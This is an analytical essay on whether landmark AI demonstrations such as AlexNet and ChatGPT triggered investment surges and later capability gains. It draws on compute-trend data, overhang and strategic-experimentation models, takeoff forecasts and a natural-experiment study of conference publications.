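# Investment surges after AI demonstrations and the capability jumps they cause

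## The question and the terms it needs

Over the past fifteen years, AI systems have become far more capable, and companies have put far more money, chips and researchers into building them. Several times, a single public result seems to have set off part of that investment. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. A *demonstration* is a public result like these that changes what people with money or talent believe AI can do. An *investment surge* is a rise in spending, chips or researchers well above what people expected before the demonstration. A *capability jump* is a gain on some measure of AI performance that is large compared with the measure's earlier trend.

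Observers usually read the sequence as cause and effect. A typical example is *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI. It says that OpenAI "kicked off the AI boom" with ChatGPT, that users and revenue followed, and that Nvidia's AI-related chip sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, uses nearly the same words about the 2012 neural network AlexNet.

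Chips were already getting cheaper, researchers were improving their methods and companies were planning larger budgets before each of these demonstrations, so some of the later capability would have come anyway. To say how much, one has to compare what happened with something nobody can observe, the *counterfactual* in which the demonstration came later or not at all.

### From a result to a better model

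A demonstration can raise later capability only through a series of steps, each of which takes time and can fail. A team shows a result. People who control budgets or choose careers change their minds and commit money. Suppliers install chips and laboratories hire staff. The laboratories then train new models, which turn out better than the old ones.

A good result may persuade few people. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia's graphics chips, and Hinton, surprised by its quality, presented it at a conference. Understanding AI recounts that he then asked Nvidia for a free card and Nvidia refused. Downloads of the Nvidia software that made such work possible fell for the next three years. The same group then trained AlexNet on the same kind of chip, and within months Google bought the group's newly formed company for $44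 million.

Investors' beliefs about what AI can do can also lag behind its actual capability. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT was a refined version of a model that had finished training early that year. The public first saw ChatGPT on 30 November, so most of its capability had existed for months before it affected investment.

After a buyer commits the money, the chips still have to reach a working data centre. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one to two quarters between sale and operation. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue. By the end of that year, it reported only weeks.

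Much of the new hardware then goes to something other than the most advanced models, so a fourfold rise in chip sales does not mean models four times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that, within AI laboratories, most research computing is used for experiments and other preparatory work.

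The last step, from training to capability, has been the most dependable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that investments in computing "have reliably delivered capability improvements". *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI and the economy, assumes that investment buys computing power, better hardware and software increase what each dollar buys, and the total determines capability. But each further improvement costs more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If the investments earn too little, companies may cut spending sharply, which would slow the growth in computing power.

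### Five demonstrations

The five results below recur throughout the literature. Most of the details come from the people who built the systems, in Hassabis's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). ChatGPT's release date comes from HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

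| Demonstration | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2012 | A neural network from Toronto that identified objects in photographs with far fewer errors than any rival in the ImageNet contest |
| AlphaGo | 9–15 March 2016 | A Go program from Google DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, by four games to one |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | An OpenAI language model with 175 billion adjustable weights, able to attempt a new task after reading a few examples of it |
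| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A free OpenAI chatbot that put a language model in front of the general public |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | An OpenAI *reasoning model*, which learns through trial and reward to work at length on a problem before answering; it solved 74% of a hard school mathematics exam, against 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o |

### What the money buys

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵. The largest figure Epoch AI gives for a training run is about 5×10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4.

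Developers can raise this number by using more chips, running them for longer, or using faster ones. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, the number of chips rose about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of the chips 1.4-fold. The first two depend largely on developers' budgets and how long they are willing to wait, so a surge in investment can increase them fairly directly. Faster chips depend on when chipmakers can produce them, though high demand may speed this up.

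*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, due to better methods and data. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) multiplies it by training compute to get "effective compute", which it estimates grows about tenfold a year. Training compute grows by a factor of four, and algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5. Algorithmic progress also seems to depend partly on investment, which pays for researchers and the experiments they run.

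*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) tracks a total that rose from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the best-known developers account for little of this directly because they rent computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing costs, including infrastructure, were just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When Anthropic rents from Amazon or Google, its bill partly pays for chips already included in their capex, so adding its bill to their capex counts those chips twice.

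A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, or one of those trained with the most compute. The two groups usually overlap. Epoch AI uses a strict version of the compute definition, under which a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

### The first jump, the surge and the later jump

People who speak of "the AlexNet moment" or "the ChatGPT moment" often fail to distinguish the capability jump shown in the demonstration, the investment surge that followed, and any further jump that the surge caused. Only the further jump can be an effect of the new money. The early ImageNet results, which the contest's organisers reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), are clear enough to separate the three.

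The winning entry in the ImageNet contest mislabelled 28.2% of the test images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut the error to 16.4% in 2012. No investment surge caused this first jump, since the Toronto team trained the network on two graphics cards. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and nearly all of them used AlexNet's type of network. In 2014, 36 teams entered. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and almost halved the year after.

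AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and five years later leaps to 800. The 200 new units would have taken a hundred years at the old pace but took five, so the leap came 95 years early. By this measure the first jump, AlexNet, was modest. Error had fallen 2.4 percentage points the year before and now fell 9.4, about four years of progress in one, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. AI Impacts likewise finds no discontinuity of more than ten years. However, the rate of past progress here is based on two contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the analyst has to choose that rate.

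Proportionally, the later gains were at least as striking. AlexNet cut the error by 36%, the 2013 winner cut the remaining error by 29%, and the 2014 winner cut it again by nearly half. But these gains are weak evidence that investment drives progress, because the new entrants had a published method to copy, and a good idea can spread without much spending.

ChatGPT is the opposite case. Its underlying model was already months old, so the release was a large demonstration but a rather small capability jump. Any further effect it had on capability must have come through the investment surge.

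### Added spending and pull-forward

A surge may add to the total that companies eventually spend, or it may only move spending earlier, which is called *pull-forward*. Suppose an industry would have spent $100 billion over four years without a demonstration, but a demonstration arrives just before the first year.

| Spending, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
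| No demonstration | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Pull-forward only | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Added spending | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |

The lower two rows are identical for three years. An observer at the end of year 3 sees $90 billion of investment instead of the $60 billion there would otherwise have been, but cannot tell which of the two rows the industry is in, and most studies of recent surges have the same limitation.

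Pull-forward still gives the industry better models in years 1 to 3 than it would have had. But early buyers get less computing for their money, because AI chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the spending in the pull-forward row buys about 15% less computing over the four years than the spending in the row with no demonstration. However, better models may bring in revenue sooner, which would pay for more chips and turn the pull-forward into added spending.

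### What would have come anyway

The first row of that table is invented, but for the real industry someone has to estimate it. The *underlying trend* is the progress that would have come without the demonstration, from cheaper chips, steady research and already planned spending. Extending a line drawn through the years before the demonstration is an obvious but flawed way to estimate this trend, because the line already includes earlier surges.

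*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly the pace at which chips improved. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every 6 months. Over those twelve years, the old pace would have multiplied compute by about 100, while the new pace multiplied it by about 40 million. An analyst will therefore attribute nearly all of the growth to something new if they take the old pace as the underlying trend, and none of it if they take the new pace.

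The data do not show whether AlexNet caused the bend. Sevilla and colleagues find no visible break, and their results barely change whether they start the fast period in 2010 or in 2012. They also see a separate group of very large models beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, but they chose its members by intuition, and growth among record-setting models was equally fast before and after that date. Doubling times in the earlier studies they review range from 3.4 months to over two years, depending on the period and the models included.

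The fast trend largely reflects decisions to spend. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes the growth mainly to companies' increasing willingness to devote data centres and engineers to large training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a period that includes the aftermath of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Part of the early growth may also have come from an *overhang*, a gap between the largest project developers could pay for and build and the largest anyone had tried.

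GPT-4's training compute was close to the trend line, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT made no difference to the size of the largest models. Epoch AI extended a fourfold yearly trend from GPT-3 and got 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, compared with its estimate of 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for newly ordered chips to have mattered much, and Epoch AI fitted the growth rate to data running up to May 2024. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given rates between about 3-fold and 7-fold a year, which imply roughly 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. That range is too wide to detect a surge that doubled or tripled the largest training run.

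A trend line can show that growth continued at its old rate, but not whether it would have done so without a new demonstration to renew investors' confidence, so researchers have also looked for other evidence. They use formal models to work out when a new result should lead a company to spend more, and what it should buy. They use natural experiments to compare companies, fields or places that a demonstration affected to different degrees. They study case histories to learn what the people who made the decisions had already planned. Time series can show whether spending and training compute changed course after a demonstration. Growth accounting divides measured gains in capability among compute, better methods and other inputs. Past forecasts show what informed people expected before they knew the result.

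## Models of why a demonstration releases money

A demonstration can release money only if companies have money, or can raise it, that they are not yet spending on AI. A model of investment surges therefore has to explain why companies held back and how fast they spend once they change their minds.

### Overhang

Overhang is easiest to measure as the ratio of the largest affordable project to the largest one tried. If the largest training run so far cost $10 million, and one company could find the money and chips for a $1 billion run, the ratio is 100. The industry would take a little over five years to grow that much at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the cost of the largest runs. A company that had just seen a convincing demonstration could try to do it in one step.

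Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the real overhang for mid-2022 in his *Takeoff speeds report*. The world's discrete graphics processors, running nonstop for a year, could perform about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. Counting all processors, including those in phones, raised this to about 2×10²⁹. Davidson guessed that one training run could use at most a tenth of the total, so the ceiling was 2×10²⁷ to 2×10²⁸ FLOP. The largest publicly known run, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 2×10²⁴. The overhang was therefore a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

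This ceiling includes all chips, whoever owns them, but the overhang a company could afford to use was probably smaller. PaLM cost about $10 million to train, so at the same prices a run 1,000 times larger would have cost $10 billion, and one 10,000 times larger would have cost $100 billion. Few companies could have spent $10 billion on one model, and probably none could have spent $100 billion. Davidson also expected the ratio to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold while the world's stock of computing rose only about fivefold. Much of that growth has already happened, as Grok 4 took about 250 times as much training compute as PaLM.

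An overhang can persist only if the larger project is possible. If engineers can't make the extra chips work together, or the chips are not for sale, no spending is being held back. The people with the money must also doubt that the project will pay, expect someone else to capture the gains, or prefer to let a rival find out first. A demonstration reduces the doubt that the project will pay. The overhang grows whenever chips get cheaper and nobody attempts a larger project.

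Davidson points out that scaling up early leaves less room for a sudden leap later, which would make very fast AI progress less likely once systems become highly capable. But he adds that a larger training run today might alert investors and bring the process forward by years.

### Testing an uncertain method

Economists model a firm's choice about whether to try an unproven method as a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with one arm that pays a known amount and another that may pay much more or nothing. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) works out what happens when several firms face the same uncertain arm and can see one another's results. Its examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site.

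Each firm divides a fixed budget between a safe business, which returns *s* a year, and the uncertain method. If the method is good, successes arrive at random, at an average rate λ a year for each full budget spent on it, and it returns *g* a year on average, which is more than *s*. If the method is bad, it never succeeds. Write *p* for the firms' shared belief that it is good and *K* for the number of full budgets going into it. As long as no success comes, the belief changes by

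d*p* = −*K*λ*p*(1 − *p*) d*t*.

By Bayes' rule, each month without a demonstration slightly lowers the probability *p* that the method is good, because a bad method never produces one and a good method sometimes does. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are multiplied by e^(−*K*λ*t*) over *t* years without a demonstration.

Suppose ten firms start with a belief of 0.30, λ is 0.2 a year, and tests use one firm's budget. The odds begin at 0.43. Three years without a success multiply the odds by 0.55, which lowers them to 0.24 and the belief to about 0.19. Then one test succeeds. Since a bad method never succeeds, the belief rises to 1, and all ten firms move their full budgets to the method. Spending on it rises tenfold, although the method itself has not changed.

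An analyst could have predicted the size of that surge from the firms' accounts, since it depends on how much they had to spend and how little of it they were spending on the method. The date is much harder to predict. At the end of the third year, the chance of a success during the fourth is about 3.5%, down from 5.4% in the first. An analyst who had every number right would have seen a more than 96% chance of no surge in the coming year, and would have grown more confident of this each year until the surge came. Even knowing that the method worked would not have helped much, because the average wait would then be five years, with a one in ten chance of a wait under about six months and a one in ten chance of one over eleven and a half years. More testing shortens the wait, so the number of firms running tests is the best available clue to the date.

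Firms will usually do too little testing, because each learns from a success no matter who pays for the test and would rather another firm paid. Suppose ten firms can each earn 1 a year from a safe business or try a method that returns 3 a year if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If they think the method has a 30% chance of being good, its expected return is 0.9 a year. A firm that tests it therefore gives up an expected 0.1 a year, while its nine rivals get the information free.

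Keller and colleagues derive the belief at which *N* firms should stop testing if they decide together:

*p** = μ*s* / [(μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*], where μ is the discount rate divided by λ.

With the numbers above, a lone firm should stop testing when its belief that the method is good falls to 0.14, and ten cooperating firms should stop at 0.02. Firms that act in their own interest generally stop where the lone firm would, regardless of their number. In the example, ten such firms run 4.7 firm-years of tests and give up on a good method 39% of the time, compared with 14.5 firm-years and 6% for cooperating firms. Keller and colleagues also find equilibria in which firms take turns testing in smaller and smaller steps and do nearly the right amount of testing, but still too slowly.

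This kind of free-riding prolongs an overhang by delaying the demonstration that would close it. It also means that the eventual surge starts from a lower level of spending.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that one success removes all doubt about a method. AlphaGo showed that a program could beat a champion at Go, but not that the same methods would earn money elsewhere. Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* lets the method succeed at either a high or a low rate, so a success raises the firms' belief that the rate is high without making them certain. If the two rates are 0.2 and 0.05 a year and the firms again begin with a belief of 0.30, a success after three years without one raises the belief to about 0.52 instead of 1. Some firms may then invest while others wait for a second success, which makes the size of the surge uncertain too.

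Weaker proof also gives firms a reason to keep testing past the point where a lone firm would stop. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), the published version of that work, a pioneer's success can lead other firms to resume testing, and the pioneer can learn from their results. The original model lacks this incentive because there is nothing left to learn after one success.

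Firms also differ in how well they can test a method. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studied two firms with unequal technologies and found that the total amount of testing was the same in all the equilibria considered, while the expected time to an answer varied. Secrecy probably matters more for AI. The basic model makes every result public, whereas *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) adds a cost of sharing results. AI laboratories announce their successes and say much less about failed training runs. After a year without announcements, an outside investor often can't tell whether the tests failed or nobody ran any, so outsiders' beliefs should fall more slowly than in the example.

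### Davidson's wake-up

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) assumes that investors "wake up" once AI is useful enough, rather than modelling what they believe. The model simulates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to 100%. Inputs to AI switch to faster growth rates once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that companies would profit from adopting the AI and could make the necessary changes within a year.

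| Input | Yearly growth before wake-up | Yearly growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment in chip research | about 4% | 17% |
| Labour in AI software research | about 20% | 25% |
| Spending on the largest training run | about 75% (implied by Davidson's projection for 2022–2030) | 97% at first, later 22% |

These rates compound continuously, so 75% means a 2.1-fold rise each year and 97% a 2.6-fold rise. The higher figure combines world spending on computing, which grows at 22%, with the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest run, which grows at about 75% until it reaches a ceiling. In other words, developers first use up the overhang and then have to wait for new chips. (Davidson's summary describes the growth in the share as threefold a year, but the 72% rate given beside it amounts to only about twofold.)

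The two growth rates for training spending are surprisingly close, and the historical 2.4-fold growth lies between them. So somebody watching only the cost of the largest runs could hardly tell whether the wake-up had happened.

Davidson calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The 22% is based on how fast other production has grown under strong demand. Munitions output in the Second World War grew at 20–45% a year, and the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC at 14–29%. For chip research, Davidson looked at American defence research, which grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and at Nvidia's research budget, which grew at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. These figures are evidence of how quickly an industry can expand when buyers are eager, but they don't explain what makes buyers eager.

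Extra money takes a long time to improve the chips themselves. In the model, each doubling of all the research ever done on chips produces about five doublings in computing per dollar. But a faster-growing annual budget adds only gradually to decades of past research, and Davidson estimates that chips would take more than ten years to start improving at the full new rate. The model also leaves out the kind of one-time jump in research spending that would be expected after a striking demonstration, and Davidson worries that this omission makes it too conservative.

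Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. Rising human investment alone would produce that increase in about eight years on a simple calculation and twelve in the full model. With AI systems also helping with the research and enlarging the economy, it would take about five years. Compared with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, the model's faster growth in training spending brings full automation forward by about two years, and the help from AI systems brings it forward by about six.

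The two-year figure comes from comparing the spending paths of two different models, so it does not estimate what would happen if nobody ever woke up. Davidson does not rank the 6% threshold among the seven most important parameters for the speed of the transition. This is weak evidence that the threshold matters little, because Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the sensitivity analysis as "superficial".

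For the study of demonstrations, the trigger matters more than any of the rates. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the year of wake-up among the model's results. Wake-up occurs when steady progress carries AI past a threshold, and spending then accelerates. If a company withheld a finished system for a year, nothing in the model would change. Davidson does expect impressive demonstrations to wake investors well before AI earns trillions of dollars, but he says that the model contains no investors weighing costs and profits, only "hacky assumptions" about how spending changes.

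### Two ways investment could respond to ChatGPT

The difference between an event and a threshold also came up when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed ChatGPT with someone online. The other person argued that ChatGPT's release had sped up the whole field by at least as many months as it had come early. Karnofsky replied that this depends on how investment responds to what people see, and described two extreme possibilities.

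A single demonstration may trigger the surge. In this model, ChatGPT created as much excitement as the field could absorb, and money and people then came in as fast as investors could raise funds and researchers could change jobs. Alternatively, the amount of investment may depend on the level of capability demonstrated, regardless of what came before. In this model, GPT-4 would have attracted about as much money in March 2023 with or without ChatGPT.

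Suppose an industry was spending $10 billion a quarter before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months later than it did but kept GPT-4 on schedule. The figures are invented.

| Spending, $ billion | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on time (either response) | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 90 |
| Three-month delay, clock response | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
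| Three-month delay, level response | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 85 |

If spending depends on the time since the release, the delay moves the whole curve back by a quarter, and spending is $5 billion lower in every quarter until it reaches its ceiling. If spending follows visible capability, it is $5 billion lower for only one quarter and catches up as soon as GPT-4 appears. Both models produce the same actual history, shown in the top row, so spending figures from after ChatGPT can't show which model is right.

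A period without better systems would be more informative, because investment should keep rising for a while if it follows a schedule but level off if it follows capability. Such periods are rare, though, because new systems have come out so often. Companies also sign contracts for chips long before they pay for them, which would keep spending rising in either case.

Karnofsky thought the truth lay somewhere in between, partly because revenue depends on both how good the systems are and how long customers have had to adopt them. He also named other systems that were attracting investors at the time, such as the image generator Midjourney. The date of any one system matters less when there are more of them.

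Even with a pure clock response, a three-month delay need not set later AI back by three months. Research continues in the meantime, and Karnofsky expected most of the progress in those months to come from laboratories that already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. His correspondent thought the effect could exceed three months because investment, talent and AI's own help with research build on one another. But if the delay makes all of these come three months later, the result also comes three months later. The setback would be longer only if the industry missed something whose timing the delay doesn't change, such as a period of cheap credit. Any estimate of ChatGPT's effect in weeks therefore depends on an assumption about the response.

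### Would a profitable scale-up already be under way?

An economist might object to the idea of an overhang. If spending a hundred times more on a training run would pay, somebody should already be doing it, or at least spending ten times more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued along related lines in a 2018 blog post that an incredibly capable AI will probably come after a slightly worse one that has already changed the world almost as much. By the same reasoning, the slightly worse AI should already have attracted almost as much money, leaving little for a later demonstration to release.

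AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses an example in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the value of a gun compared with its cost would not, because the extra effort would offset most of the gain. Similarly, if more hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers should already be using huge amounts of it, unless the opportunity had only just appeared. AI Impacts says this argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

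Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Christiano's post in 2021, in a transcript published under both their names. He accepts that one can nearly always find a slightly worse predecessor, but argues that the predecessor "wasn't what provided the exciting result" that persuaded a board to invest $100 million in scaling up. That sum is about ten times the estimated cost of PaLM, the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022. In Yudkowsky's other examples, nearly the same technology produced quite different results. He says that AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in computer Go, and that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

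These examples are all famous successes, picked after the fact. They show that large gaps can exist, but not how often they do. Boards have also invested heavily in exciting results that led to nothing.

The bandit model helps settle part of the argument, because an overhang persists in it even though its firms are perfectly rational. At a belief of 0.19, the method in the example has an expected return of 0.57, compared with 1 from the safe business, so no firm is ignoring a profit it knows about. After a success, the expected return rises to 3 and spending increases tenfold. The efficiency objection rules out large gaps that informed investors agree would be profitable to close, but not gaps that look unprofitable until somebody succeeds. Free-riding makes those gaps last longer.

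Christiano's side of the argument is therefore stronger once a method is known to work. Before AlexNet, the companies that could have paid for much larger neural networks had good reason to doubt that they would work. Today, a company that believes a model ten times larger would pay for itself has many rivals that believe the same, and it is limited mainly by cost and the supply of chips and power. Another demonstration would release a lot of money only if it removed a doubt investors still had, such as whether a new training method works or whether customers will pay for the result.

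Investors may still have large doubts. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile if AI could eventually do all human work, for which employers now pay about $50 trillion a year. The result, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, is around $25 trillion in a single year, fifty times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Either investors are passing up an enormous profit, or they doubt that full automation is close or that they would profit from it, or the model is wrong.

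## Natural experiments after AlexNet and ChatGPT

Economic models can explain how a demonstration releases money, but not how much a particular one released. Natural experiments can help estimate the amount by using companies or fields that the demonstration barely affected to indicate what would have happened without it. The most useful of these studies concern AlexNet and ChatGPT.

### The size of AlexNet's jump

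The estimate that AlexNet came about three years early assumes that error rates fall by the same amount each year, which can't last long because they would soon reach zero. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. Using the logarithm assumes that the same fraction of the remaining mistakes disappears each year, while using the reciprocal assumes that the number of images a program labels per mistake grows by the same amount each year.

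| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Second gain divided by first | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

The last column is the ratio minus the one year that actually passed, rounded. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw rate, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

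All three answers depend on the progress made between just two contests, in 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled one percentage point more of the images, AlexNet would have come about 6, 9 or 12 years early, and the last figure would pass the ten-year mark that AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity. If it had mislabelled one point fewer, AlexNet would have come between one and a half and three years early. The 2011 contest is also a poor guide to the field's pace because it drew fewer teams than the 2010 contest, which had 11, according to Understanding AI. If the low turnout held back the 2011 result, the earlier trend was steeper than it appears and AlexNet's jump was smaller.

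### Who published more after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) looks for effects of AlexNet in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences cover AI, including computer vision, machine learning and language processing. The other 47, which cover subjects such as databases, cryptography and software engineering, are the comparison group.

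The simplest comparison would subtract the change at the other conferences from the change at the AI conferences. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They used a *generalised synthetic control* instead, which predicts the number of papers that a group of organisations would have had at conference *i* in year *t* without AlexNet:

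expected papers = α*ᵢ* + η*ₜ* + λ*ᵢ*·*fₜ* + β*xᵢₜ*.

Here α*ᵢ* is the conference's usual level, η*ₜ* is a change common to all conferences that year, and *xᵢₜ* is the total number of papers at the conference. *fₜ* stands for hidden trends that affect some conferences more than others, such as a general rise in companies' interest in research. The method first estimates these trends from the 47 comparison conferences. It then uses the years before 2012 to estimate λ*ᵢ*, how strongly each AI conference followed them. Finally, it extends the prediction past 2012. The estimated effect is the gap between actual and predicted papers.

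The table gives the average effect for 2012–2019, in papers per AI conference per year. The first count credits a group with a whole paper if at least one author belongs to it. The second divides each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Average papers per conference, all 57 | Effect, whole papers | Effect, divided papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
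| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The gains of firms and top universities overlap heavily. Papers written only by industry authors account for about 8 of the extra papers per conference, while papers that firms wrote with universities account for about 41. Large companies outside the technology industry showed no detectable change. When Ahmed and Wahed removed the ten biggest technology companies, the effect for all firms fell from about 47 papers to 20, so the increase extended beyond giants like Google and Microsoft.

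The effect also grew over time, which the average doesn't show. For large technology firms, it was small from 2012 to 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Some delay was inevitable because the 2012 conferences had already chosen their papers when AlexNet won that October. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the later growth followed the spread of training on many graphics chips at once and, from 2016, of chips designed for neural networks.

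### Weaknesses of the comparison

2012 works as a natural experiment only if companies weren't already preparing for AlexNet's success. The people closest to ImageNet were surprised by it. Fei-Fei Li, who created the contest, had begun to wonder whether the project had failed. Understanding AI quotes her saying that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

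Researchers, especially in speech, had signs before AlexNet that neural networks trained on graphics chips were promising. In 2009, Hinton told about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, and a Stanford group published a method for training large networks on graphics chips. Google started a neural-network project, Google Brain, in 2011. Some of the companies' later research would therefore probably have happened without AlexNet, but later or with less of it on images.

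Ahmed and Wahed tested for early effects by pretending that the event had happened in 2009, and found no detectable change between then and 2012. Using the same method, they found no effect after 2012 at two software-engineering conferences, where none was expected. These tests make it unlikely that firms were already joining AI conferences in large numbers before 2012, but they can't rule out plans that would have produced papers in 2013 or 2014 anyway.

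The comparison group is also not fully isolated from AlexNet's effects, because it includes conferences on robotics, web search, computer graphics and chip design, all fields that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) later changed. If firms published more at those conferences because of AlexNet, the estimated effect is too small. But a Microsoft researcher who switches from databases to machine learning adds a paper to one group and removes one from the other, which widens the gap by two. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this may exaggerate the later effects. They reply that companies were publishing less research overall, but that doesn't show how many researchers moved between fields of computer science.

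The adjustment for conference size may cause a larger problem, because AI conferences grew so much. The model predicts that large technology firms will contribute to about 7 of every 100 papers a conference adds, but they contributed to about 12 of every 100 across the whole sample. If an AI conference doubles from 500 to 1,000 papers and the firms' share stays at 12%, they gain about 61 papers. The model predicts a gain of 35, so the remaining 26 look like an effect of AlexNet. Similarly, universities ranked 201–300 would seem to lose about 10 papers even if their share stayed the same. This can't explain everything, because firms' share was similar in the two groups before 2012 and then rose at all ten AI conferences. But it makes the exact figures, especially the losses of lower-ranked universities, less reliable than their narrow margins of error suggest.

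Even a perfect comparison would include the effects of everything that happened to AI but not to the rest of computer science after 2012. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 came in the middle of the period, and most of the growth in firms' papers came afterwards. The early years best isolate the effect of AlexNet, and the effect in those years was small.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. A company can spend heavily and keep the results secret, or it can offer a professor a part-time post and gain a share in papers the professor would have written anyway. Yann LeCun, for instance, worked for both Facebook and New York University, so under the whole-paper count each of his papers counted for both. Papers also count equally even though the research behind them varies enormously in cost. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo,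 when the annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's entire robotics laboratory was $90 million.

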